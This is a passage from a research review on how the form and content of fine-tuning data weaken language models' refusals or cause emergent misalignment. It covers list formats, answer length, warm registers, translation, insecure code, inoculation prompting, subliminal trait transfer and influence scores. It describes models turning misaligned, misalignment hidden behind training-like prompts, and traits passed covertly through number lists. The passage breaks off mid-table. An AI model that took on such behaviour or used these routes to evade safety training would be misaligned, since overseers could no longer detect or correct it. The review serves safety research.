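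The attack success rate rose after every kind of training, but it rose sharply when the training and test styles matched. Training on lists raised it most overall, including on requests in other styles, and training on the original mixture of styles raised it least. Moving the style phrase from the beginning of the instruction to the end made little difference. Mixing in instructions with no style phrase greatly reduced the extra increase from matching styles.

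This complicates the result from He and colleagues, because many of their test requests ask for something like a list. Two of the examples in their paper begin "Give step-by-step instructions" and "Outline the steps". Some of the 42.5-point rise may therefore have occurred because the training format matched the test requests, and the rise might be smaller on requests that don't call for steps. The spillover to other styles in the newer experiment suggests that some of it would remain.

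The newer experiment has its own weakness as a test of layout. It put the style phrase in the request and had GPT-4o write a new answer for each version, so the substance changed along with the form. For example, a poem about saving money probably contains less advice than a list on the same topic. The older experiment is better on this point because it kept the questions and reworked the existing answers.

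The wording of test requests affects how often a model complies, even without further fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues gave 36 released models harmful requests with and without phrases such as "create a list of", and 32 complied more often with the phrases. A team comparing two data layouts should therefore test both fine-tuned models on requests in several styles and report the results for each style separately.

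### Answer length

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grouped ordinary examples by answer length and found that the shortest weakened refusals most. But naturally short answers come from different tasks than long ones. Short answers label a review as positive, name a capital or give the result of a sum, while long answers explain and advise, so the difference in refusals could come from the task as well as the length. *DataShield* found many short-answer tasks among the least risky Dolly examples, so short answers evidently don't all have the same effect. Gradient-based scores can't show whether length itself is responsible either, because some of them favour short answers for mathematical reasons.

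The main argument for an effect of length is that short answers give their opening tokens more weight in training. Training usually averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, so the first five tokens of each answer get all the weight in a batch of five-token answers but only 5% in a batch of hundred-token answers. If refusals depend on the opening tokens, this difference could be enough to explain the damage.

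To test whether the damage comes more from the extra weight on the openings of answers or from learning to be brief, a team could compare three versions of the same data: full answers, full answers with the loss counted on only the first five tokens, and answers cut off after five tokens and followed by the marker that ends a reply. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the loss in the second version. That version is therefore equivalent to cutting the answers off without teaching the model to stop there. If it does as much damage as the third, the weight on the openings matters more than learning to be brief.

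The third version produces a model that replies in fragments, and judges can count useless fragments as harmful, as we saw earlier with the one-letter replies.

Cutting a long answer also doesn't produce a naturally short one. It might leave "The capital of France is", whereas a naturally short answer would start with the information: "Paris". Asking a writer or a language model to condense each answer gives more natural text, but it changes the first token, which is also the problem with lists.

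Padding short answers has different side effects. Filler at the front replaces the answer's opening. Filler at the end avoids that, but if every answer ends with the same offer of further help, the model soon predicts it perfectly, and the many extra tokens add little training. Varying the filler solves this problem but adds new content. I think the weighting test is the better first experiment because it doesn't change the wording.

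### Warm and cold replies

Register, the way a text is worded, is harder to edit with a script. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations warmer, with instructions to preserve each reply's facts and not make it much longer. After fine-tuning on the warm replies, five models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

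Training hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The largest change was in Llama-3.1-70B, whose refusal rate fell from 95.4% to 93.5%, and two of the five models refused slightly more often.

This result is encouraging, but the training data make it hard to generalise. The team sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, one of which was refusals, so roughly a sixth of the data showed the model declining a request in a warmer tone. Much smaller amounts of safety data can protect a model. When Xiao and colleagues added 50 safety examples in poem style to their 10,000 poem requests, Llama's ASR fell by 1.5 points instead of rising by 39.4. With safety examples in mixed styles, it still rose by 16.6 points. Warm data without any warm refusals might therefore do more damage than the data in the warmth study did.

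Refusals of ordinary questions changed much more. Ibrahim and colleagues counted replies containing phrases such as "I can't" or "as an AI". Out of 14,000 replies to medical questions, the original Llama-3.1-70B gave 633 of these and the warm version gave 50. A cold version, fine-tuned with the same settings on the same conversations in a flat and direct tone, gave 710, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the drop.

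The drop didn't occur in every model. After warm training, the refusal count over all four sets of questions rose from 177 to 559 in Mistral-Small and barely changed in Qwen-2.5-32B, from 306 to 304. Keyword matching is also a poor measure here, because changing the register changes the words a model uses to decline. A warm model might refuse gently without using any phrase on the list, or it might write "I can't imagine how hard this must be" and be counted as refusing even though it then answers the question. A judge that reads the whole reply is more reliable for a study of register.

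The team also checked whether reply length explained the errors. Warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and controlling for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth from 7.4 to 7.0 points. But a model's reply length results from its training, so this control has the same problem as controlling for drift. Matching the lengths of the warm and cold training replies would be a cleaner check.

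The same design would suit an overconfident register, which token attribution has flagged as another suspect.

### Web documents and question-and-answer pairs

Form can also mean the kind of document a model trains on. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, but for emergent misalignment, so their results don't directly concern lost refusals. They picked web documents that strongly activated a model's internal features linked to misaligned behaviour, many of them about villains or domination. They used these documents in two ways. In one, a language model wrote a question to fit each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed menus and other web clutter but kept the author's content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as a starting point for a new question and answer.

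They also repeated the experiment with random documents. For Gemma-3-27B, trained on 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate, the shares of misaligned replies were as follows, with the shares of incoherent replies in brackets:

| Training text | Random documents | Selected documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents | 1.7% (37%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| New question-and-answer pairs | 4.0% (9%) | 10.4% (10%) |

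The web documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment in any of the three models tested, but new pairs based on the same documents did in both Gemma models. Content also mattered, since across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned reply were 2.3 times as high with pairs from selected documents as with pairs from random ones.

The gap between the two kinds of text comes partly from scoring, because an incoherent reply can't count as misaligned. Among coherent replies, about 6.7% were misaligned after training on the selected web documents and about 11.5% after training on the new pairs. Each figure comes from one training run and eight test questions, so the difference could easily shrink in a repeat.

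The cleaned-up web documents were also answers to questions, so the question-and-answer format alone may not explain the damage. In the new pairs, a language model wrote the answers to fit the questions, and it may have changed the content in doing so, for example by turning a story about a manipulative character into advice on manipulation. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the model's phrasing matters. They suggest testing human-written answers on the same subjects, which would help to separate the two.

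### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word of an answer but is supposed to preserve its meaning. Hawkins and colleagues compared models before and after training in each language. To isolate the effect of the language itself, we compare training on the translation with training on the English original. Their results on English test requests let us do this for two languages. They used two strengths of LoRA, set by the factor that scales the added weights, and averaged three seeds at each. The table gives the difference in compliance with harmful requests in percentage points.

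| Model | Portuguese, stronger | Portuguese, weaker | Hindi, stronger | Hindi, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | +6.5 | −7.3 | +11.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +11.1 | +7.1 | +12.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +2.7 | +1.8 | −33.3 | −20.8 |

In Llama, both translations did more harm than English at either strength. In Gemma, whether Portuguese did more harm than English depended on the training settings. Hindi made Qwen much less compliant, though the Hindi-trained model also showed signs of general decline. A claim that one language is safer to train on would need to specify the model and the settings.

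The language of the test requests can also reverse the result. After stronger training in Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 50.5% of harmful requests in English, up from 34.5%, but with 13.7% in Hindi, down from 23.0%. Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages, but training in Portuguese quadrupled the number of harmful Portuguese requests it complied with.

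Translation can change the accuracy and length of the data as well as its language. Native speakers checked a tenth of each dataset and judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. These errors may be why the Irish data, unlike the data in other languages, didn't make Gemma-3-1B more compliant. Tokenisers usually split Hindi or Greek into more tokens than the same text in English, so even a perfect translation may give a model more tokens to learn from, and less familiar ones.

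### What else a rewriter changes

A language model asked to change one property of a text usually changes others. It may fix the spelling, swap unusual words for common ones, and make the answer shorter or more predictable. Predictability is a particular concern because Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did far less damage than fine-tuning it on the original ones. A rewriter could therefore make a dataset safer by bringing it closer to what the model would have written, which would hide some of the harm caused by the property under study.

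In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to cancel the unintended changes a model makes when it rewrites text. They study how a property such as positive sentiment changes the scores given by reward models, which developers use to train other models to write better replies. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change, so comparing an original text with its rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. Instead, they have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so only the sentiment should differ.

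Applied to fine-tuning on lists, the estimate would be

effect of lists = ASR after training on answers rewritten as lists − ASR after training on those lists rewritten as prose

In a made-up example, the original answers give an ASR of 13%, the lists 55%, and the lists turned back into prose 25%. Comparing the lists with the original answers gives an effect of 42 points, but 12 of those come from the rewriting itself, so the corrected effect is 30 points.

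Reber and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased under two main assumptions. The side effects must have the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and they must add to the score without interacting with the property. In the fine-tuning version, we could write the two ASRs as

ASR(lists) = a(list) + s₁

ASR(lists turned back into prose) = a(prose) + s₂

where a is the contribution of the layout and s₁ and s₂ are those of the side effects. Subtracting gives the right answer only if s₁ and s₂ are equal on average. Corrected spelling should cancel, since a typo needs fixing only once. Lost details may not, because the second version has gone through the rewriter twice and could lose more of them. Length may not cancel either if the rewriter drops linking words to make a list and adds new ones to make prose.

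The second assumption is also doubtful for refusals. ASR can't exceed 100%, so a side effect that adds ten points to a low ASR may add almost nothing to a high one. The method was also built for scores of single replies, while here each score requires a whole training run. The method is still useful as a control, though it doesn't guarantee a sound comparison.

The cold replies in the warmth study come close to this design, because Ibrahim and colleagues made them by rewriting the warm ones, so both sets had been through GPT-4o. But they asked for concise messages in the cold version, while for the warm version they asked only that replies not become much longer. These different instructions may have made the two versions differ in length as well as warmth, even though both were rewritten.

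A neutral paraphrase is a simpler control. The same language model rewords each answer without changing the property under study, and the team trains on three versions: the originals, the paraphrases and the answers with the property changed. Comparing results from the originals and the paraphrases estimates the effect of rewriting in general, while comparing the paraphrases with the changed answers estimates the effect of the property. Each answer goes through the rewriter only once, so lost details have less chance to build up. The main risk is that the paraphrases change too little. If the rewriter replaces a tenth of the words in a paraphrase but half of them when making an answer warmer, the estimated effect of warmth will still include some of the effect of rewriting.

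Whichever control a team chooses, it should measure how the rewriting changed the data before starting any training runs. Useful measures include the number of tokens, the variety of words in passages of equal length, and the probability the original model assigns to each answer, with the first few tokens measured separately. People should also read a sample of pairs and check that both answers contain the same facts. If a rewrite fails the check, the team needs to drop every version of that answer so that the datasets still cover the same questions.

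Some differences come from the property being tested and should stay. For example, a warm reply may be less predictable because it is warm. Other differences are accidental artifacts of the rewriter, and the easiest way to detect them is to repeat the experiment with a rewriter from a different model family. For lists, a script that only adds numbers and line breaks could serve as a third rewriter, since it adds no words.

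## Changing the content or its context: toxicity, topic and framing

Rewriting an answer as a list or in a warmer tone is meant to preserve its substance. Other experiments change the substance, or keep the answers the same and change the request before them. Most of these experiments measure emergent misalignment, so their results may not apply to the loss of refusals, but some have unusually good controls.

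### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment this way, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant writes code with security holes. The user doesn't ask for the holes and the assistant doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. The team also trained models on two control datasets:

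| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code | 20% |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | Almost none |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The 20% comes from eight questions that the team chose because they showed interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

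The secure version shows that fine-tuning on coding tasks isn't enough to cause the misalignment. The educational version is more informative because its answers are identical to the insecure ones, so no property of the answers alone, such as their length, layout, opening tokens or security holes, can explain the difference between the two models. The cause must involve the request, or how the request and the answer fit together. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the user asks for insecure code, the request explains the answer, so there is no need to assume that the assistant is malicious.

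These versions cover three of the four combinations in a two-by-two design. The fourth, an educational request followed by secure code, would show whether the request has an effect of its own.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a Qwen model's losses and gradients on the insecure and educational data, and concluded that the model picks up the intent in the request, not surface patterns in the tokens. That may be right, but a request for insecure code also makes insecure code easier to predict, which would change the gradients even if the model didn't represent intent.

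Later work found that the educational version isn't entirely harmless. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and seven seeds. The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the team wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In GPT-4o, the rate for educational models was 0.3%. In at least one model, then, the educational request seems to have tied some of the misalignment to prompts that resemble the training data, so the usual test questions don't elicit it.

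Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Anyone comparing two versions of a dataset should therefore test the models on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

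The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* saved checkpoints during training on insecure code and compared them with models trained on secure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which their alignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code models.

### Inoculation prompting

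The educational request suggests a more general method of leaving a dataset's answers unchanged and adding an instruction that requests their bad property. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add such an instruction to the system prompt during training and remove it for testing.

Their simplest example uses maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Qwen2.5-7B learned both habits when trained with a neutral system prompt. When the training prompt told it to respond in Spanish, 75% of its later answers were in English, in capital letters. When the training prompt told it to write in capitals, 96% were in lower-case Spanish. These figures come from tests with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers. With a slightly different neutral prompt, the 75% fell to 35%, so the numbers depend a good deal on the test prompt.

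The team's instruction for emergent misalignment, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on harmless tasks and unpopular aesthetic preferences. In GPT-4.1-mini, misalignment fell from about 20% to about 3%, according to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

A training prompt's meaning affects whether it prevents misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested one prompt that described a model that writes code with subtle errors, and a similarly worded control that described a model that writes code but didn't mention errors. Only the prompt that mentioned errors prevented the misalignment. If any unusual prompt could do this by teaching the model to misbehave only when it sees that prompt, the control should have worked too.

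Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, and training updates the model less on tokens it already expects. But smaller updates can't be the whole explanation, because the models still wrote insecure code when tested without the instruction. The instruction seems to have changed what the models learned, as well as how much.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on toxic text in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Qwen base model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, with instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five instructions led to less harassing replies than training without an instruction and asking the model to be respectful at test time. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" worked less well. The damage done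 by the same toxic replies can therefore depend on what the user appears to have asked for, which a toxicity score computed from the replies alone can't measure.

Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave more protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four combinations of model and task. The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In a task where models learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

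Neither paper gives much evidence that inoculation protects refusals. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models gave slightly more harmful replies than models trained on the same data without the instruction, though the difference wasn't significant. Wichers and colleagues found a slight improvement in two models trained to cheat on coding tasks, more harmful compliance in a third, and no significant difference after training on the Reddit replies. These mixed results aren't surprising, because an instruction to misbehave followed by an answer that obeys it is also an example of complying with a bad request.

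Later prompts can also bring back behaviour that inoculation suppressed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data plus 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When given the answer format used in those examples, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers used the same prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100%, and even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce hidden states similar to those of the inoculation prompt. Hidden-state similarity predicted this effect better than similarity in wording did.

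### Topic and task

Most comparisons between topics also change the task the user asks for. A medical dataset may consist of advice and a sports dataset of match summaries, so a difference in results could come from the topic or the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts, and each prompt has a good and a bad answer.

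They fine-tuned models on the bad answers from one combination at a time and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was likely to give bad tutoring in finance too. However, misalignment did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

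Some of this may come from the test prompts rather than from what the model learned. It is easier to give a plausible but harmful answer to a question about a risky investment than to a request to summarise a maths passage. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for such an answer, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings did receive more misaligned answers. Comparing training datasets on the same test prompts avoids part of the problem.

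*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of its training prompts but kept the content fixed, for example by turning a coding task into a request for advice. It concluded that the format affects how much misalignment the data cause. It also compared the internal directions along which different datasets had shifted an Olmo model towards misalignment. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated (−0.04). The term "emergent misalignment" may therefore cover different changes inside the model.

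To study task difficulty, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which the team arbitrarily labelled aligned and misaligned. They then fine-tuned the model on misaligned answers in one topic. The misaligned behaviour spread further to other topics on tasks the model had originally learned well. This relationship was weaker, but still present, after accounting for how much of the behaviour the model had learned in the training topic.

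This is a correlation across six tasks that differ in more than difficulty. Changing the difficulty of a single task would be a stronger test. The artificial answers also have no harmful meaning, so the experiment is about how training generalises and provides little evidence about refusals.

### Similarity to the safety-training data

A dataset's effect on safety can also depend on how the model originally learned to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied that earlier training in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained base versions of Llama-2 to follow instructions, mixing in examples of safe replies to harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on four datasets: Alpaca, Samsum, 100 harmless list examples and 100 openly harmful examples.

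For each of these datasets, they ranked the safety examples by

similarity of safety example z = average over fine-tuning examples x of cos(f(z), f(x))

Here f is the model's internal representation at the last token of an example, and the cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Some models were trained on the most similar safety examples and others on the least similar. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

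| Model and number of safety examples | Similar: before → after | Dissimilar: before → after | Rise, similar | Rise, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | 7.0 → 56.3 | 6.7 → 54.2 | 49.3 | 47.5 |
| 7B, 1,000 | 21.7 → 64.6 | 21.3 → 61.5 | 42.9 | 40.2 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 16.7 → 71.0 | 10.3 → 65.6 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| 13B, 1,000 | 30.0 → 77.4 | 24.7 → 69.0 | 47.4 | 44.3 |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that safety training is less durable when its examples are similar to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on dissimilar safety examples ended up safer in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points. But in the 13B model, much of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The average rise in harmfulness during fine-tuning was only 1.7 points larger with similar examples, and in one row it was smaller. The main results also have no error bars. Similarity may well matter, but the evidence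 for it is weaker than it appears from the final scores.

The experiment shows more clearly that the same fine-tuning data can have opposite effects on different models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful replies from 3.3% to 32.3% in the 7B model trained on all 7,774 safety examples, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.3% in the version trained without any.

A dataset's average answer length, toxicity and topic stay the same whichever model it is used to fine-tune, but its similarity to the safety data depends on which safety data we compare it with. Suppose one developer's safety examples are mostly step-by-step requests and another's are mostly conversations. If the similarity explanation is right, a dataset of recipes could do more damage to the first developer's model, and a dataset of customer chats could do more damage to the second's. A ranking of datasets from one model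 might then not hold for another, and outsiders couldn't correct it because companies rarely publish their safety data.

Similarity among a dataset's examples may also matter. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by their internal representations and took 100 from a group of list questions. After training on these, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 56.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They attribute the difference to the group's uniformity, but its list format could also explain it. Testing a uniform group of ordinary prose answers and a varied collection of lists would separate the two explanations.

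### Harmful and toxic examples

The same experiments let us compare harmful and harmless content directly. The 7B model trained on all the safety examples gave 64.0% harmful replies after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful requests and answers, and 69.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless lists. For the 13B model, the rates were 73.3% with the harmful examples and 67.7% with the lists. The lists gave the higher rate in all seven safety-trained versions of the 7B model, and the harmful examples did in all seven versions of the 13B model. But those versions were all fine-tuned on the same two sets of 100 examples, so we don't know how much a different selection would change the result.

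Fine-tuning data can cause severe damage without openly harmful content, though such content may cause a different kind of damage. Adding safety examples equal to 10% of the fine-tuning data reduced harmful replies in the 7B model from 64.0% to 44.3% for the harmful set, but only from 69.7% to 60.7% for the lists. Datasets with similar attack success rates can therefore need different remedies.

Harmful examples aren't the same as toxic ones, though. We saw that openly harmful answers can have toxicity scores near zero, while a toxic reply may insult someone without helping anyone do harm. To separate their effects, an experiment could cross the two properties:

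| | Polite wording | Insulting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | Polite refusal | Insulting refusal |
| Complies with the request | Polite harmful help | Insulting harmful help |

If toxic language weakens refusals by itself, the insulting versions should do more damage in both rows. If the damage comes from learning to comply, it should differ between rows but not between columns. A third row with insulting and polite answers to harmless questions would be closer to the data most people use.

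Toxic text can have a different effect earlier in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding text from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. They trained two seeds for each mixture. As the 4chan share rose, the models produced more toxic text by default. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly, and simple classifiers applied to their internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately.

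The clearer representation made toxicity easier to remove by steering, which shifts the model's activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. Some of the steered models trained on 4chan text became less toxic than steered models trained only on clean text, and lost less of their general ability. But adding still more 4chan text eventually made the steered models more toxic again.

This doesn't mean that toxic fine-tuning data are safe, because the models did not refuse requests to begin with and the benefit appeared only after a further intervention. Earlier exposure can also make later damage worse. In the artificial setting of Askin and colleagues, increasing the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the later spread of misalignment on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but hardly changed it on the easiest task.

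### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In all the experiments so far, a careful reader could see what differed between the datasets, but that may not be possible with subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on those lists. The student came to prefer owls too. Students could also pick up misalignment this way.

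van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. Their control students trained on numbers from the same model without the trait. In the most striking case, a Qwen control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

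Training offers a way to explain this. At each position in a list, the average push on a number's score is

push = teacher's probability − student's probability

If a love of owls raises the teacher's chance of choosing 747 from, say, 1.0% to 1.2%, no reader would notice, but thousands of lists with such small shifts push the student in a consistent direction. The student may match these shifts most easily by making the same internal change that gave the teacher its trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account: it identified a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction's influence from the training data prevented the student from learning the trait.

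The effect is far from universal. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA rank, which sets how many independent directions the added weights can use. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

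The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

These findings make the replication's negative results harder to interpret. van der Weijden and colleagues used only rank 8, while Nief and colleagues found that some preferences transfer best at rank 64, so another rank might have worked for Ministral. Nief and colleagues also found that results vary much more with the particular numbers a teacher generates than with the training seed. The replication used one set of numbers per trait and varied only the training seed, so its error bars are probably too narrow.

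Misalignment can also pass through more useful data. Askin and colleagues had misaligned Llama-3.1-8B teachers answer ordinary questions and removed the misaligned answers. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the teachers solved maths problems instead, the students' rate was 25.6%. Some bad advice may have slipped through the filter in the first case, but that is less plausible for maths solutions. Students trained on an aligned teacher's solutions would be a better baseline than the original model.

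*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, such as a preference for a different colour, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student became the teacher of the next.

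None of these studies shows that training on number lists removes refusals of harmful requests. The closest result is that Qwen usually declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, and declined fewer after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured a particular politician. The drop could simply mean Qwen now had an answer.

Even so, subliminal learning shows that no list of readable features can be complete. Two sets of number lists can match in length, layout, topic, register and toxicity and still change a model differently. A regression on those features would find no cause, but that wouldn't mean the datasets were equivalent. Teams should record which model wrote each example and what system prompt that model had, because these may predict an effect that can't be seen in the text.

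It also complicates rewriting experiments. If a team prompts a model to be warm and then fine-tunes the same model on its warm rewrites, the new behaviour could come from the visible wording or from a hidden trace of the prompt. Using a rewriter from another model family should reduce this risk, since the student and teacher in these experiments usually started from the same model. The team could also have the warm-prompted model write number lists and fine-tune on those. If the numbers alone changed refusals, the wording of the replies couldn't be the only cause.

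## Influence scores for single training examples

A list of readable features can miss the cause of a regression, so it is arguably better to start from the examples themselves. An influence score estimates how much one training example changes a chosen behaviour, usually from the gradient that the example produces. Researchers can compute it without first guessing which features, such as length or toxicity, matter. However, a high score doesn't explain why an example has its effect, and the estimate relies on approximations that can fail badly.

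### One gradient step

Training on an example z moves the model's weights θ a small distance against the gradient of the example's loss:

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss. Now take a target answer z′, such as an answer that complies with a harmful request. If the step is small, the loss on the target changes almost in a straight line:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

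Putting the first equation into the second gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η × ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

The left side is how far the loss on the harmful answer falls, and the right side is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. Training on z makes the harmful answer more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. With gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1) and a learning rate of 0.01, the dot product is 5 and the loss falls by about 0.05.

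The dot product's main advantage is that it takes much less compute than measuring the effect of each example directly, which would mean leaving out one example at a time and retraining thousands of times. The dot product needs only one gradient per example. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that scoring a whole dataset with *GradShield*, their method for filtering fine-tuning data, took about as long as one epoch of training.

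The target can be based on only the first token of a reply, rather than a complete answer. Hu and colleagues use the score a model gives to "I" as the first token of its reply to a harmful request, minus the score it gives to "Sure". This difference has a gradient, but attack success rate (ASR) does not, because ASR counts each reply as either a success or a failure.

### The inverse Hessian

A dot product describes a single step on a single example. In a real run, the other examples push back. Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, take this into account by supposing that training has finished at a minimum of the total loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If example m then gets a little extra weight w, the minimum moves until the gradients cancel again:

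H × (change in θ) + w × ∇ℓ(z_m) = 0

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights move in each direction. Solving for the change in θ gives the influence of example m on a behaviour φ:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_m)

The inverse Hessian reduces an example's influence in directions of high curvature, where the rest of the data strongly constrain the weights. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the target gradient is (1, 1). An example with gradient (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 with the target gradient, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes these to 0.3 and 1. The first example now scores lower because the other examples would soon reverse most of the weight change it causes.

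For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, introduced in 2018, reduces this number by treating each layer separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would still have about 280 trillion entries. To make the calculation feasible, EK-FAC also uses the fact that a token's gradient for a layer is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. It stores one matrix for how the inputs vary together and another for how the output gradients vary together, with about 34 million entries in total. It then derives a set of directions from these matrices and estimates the curvature along each direction from the data.

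This ignores interactions between layers and assumes that inputs and output gradients are roughly independent. Neither simplification is quite accurate, so the mathematics alone can't show that the scores are reliable. The usual check is a retraining test, which removes the highest-scoring examples or keeps only those, then retrains the model and measures the behaviour.

### Why short answers score highly

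The loss on an answer is normally averaged over its tokens, so the gradient is too. Token gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. If each had size 1 and they were all at right angles to each other, the average over four tokens would have size 0.5 and the average over a hundred would have size 0.1.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a second reason. The first token of an answer is hard to predict because many openings are plausible, and so is the end-of-reply marker when it comes after only a few words. These two high losses raise the average more in a short answer than in a long one. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while most answers of 40 to 49 tokens had losses between 1 and 4.

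A made-up example shows what this does to the ranking. The target gradient is (1, 0):

| | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
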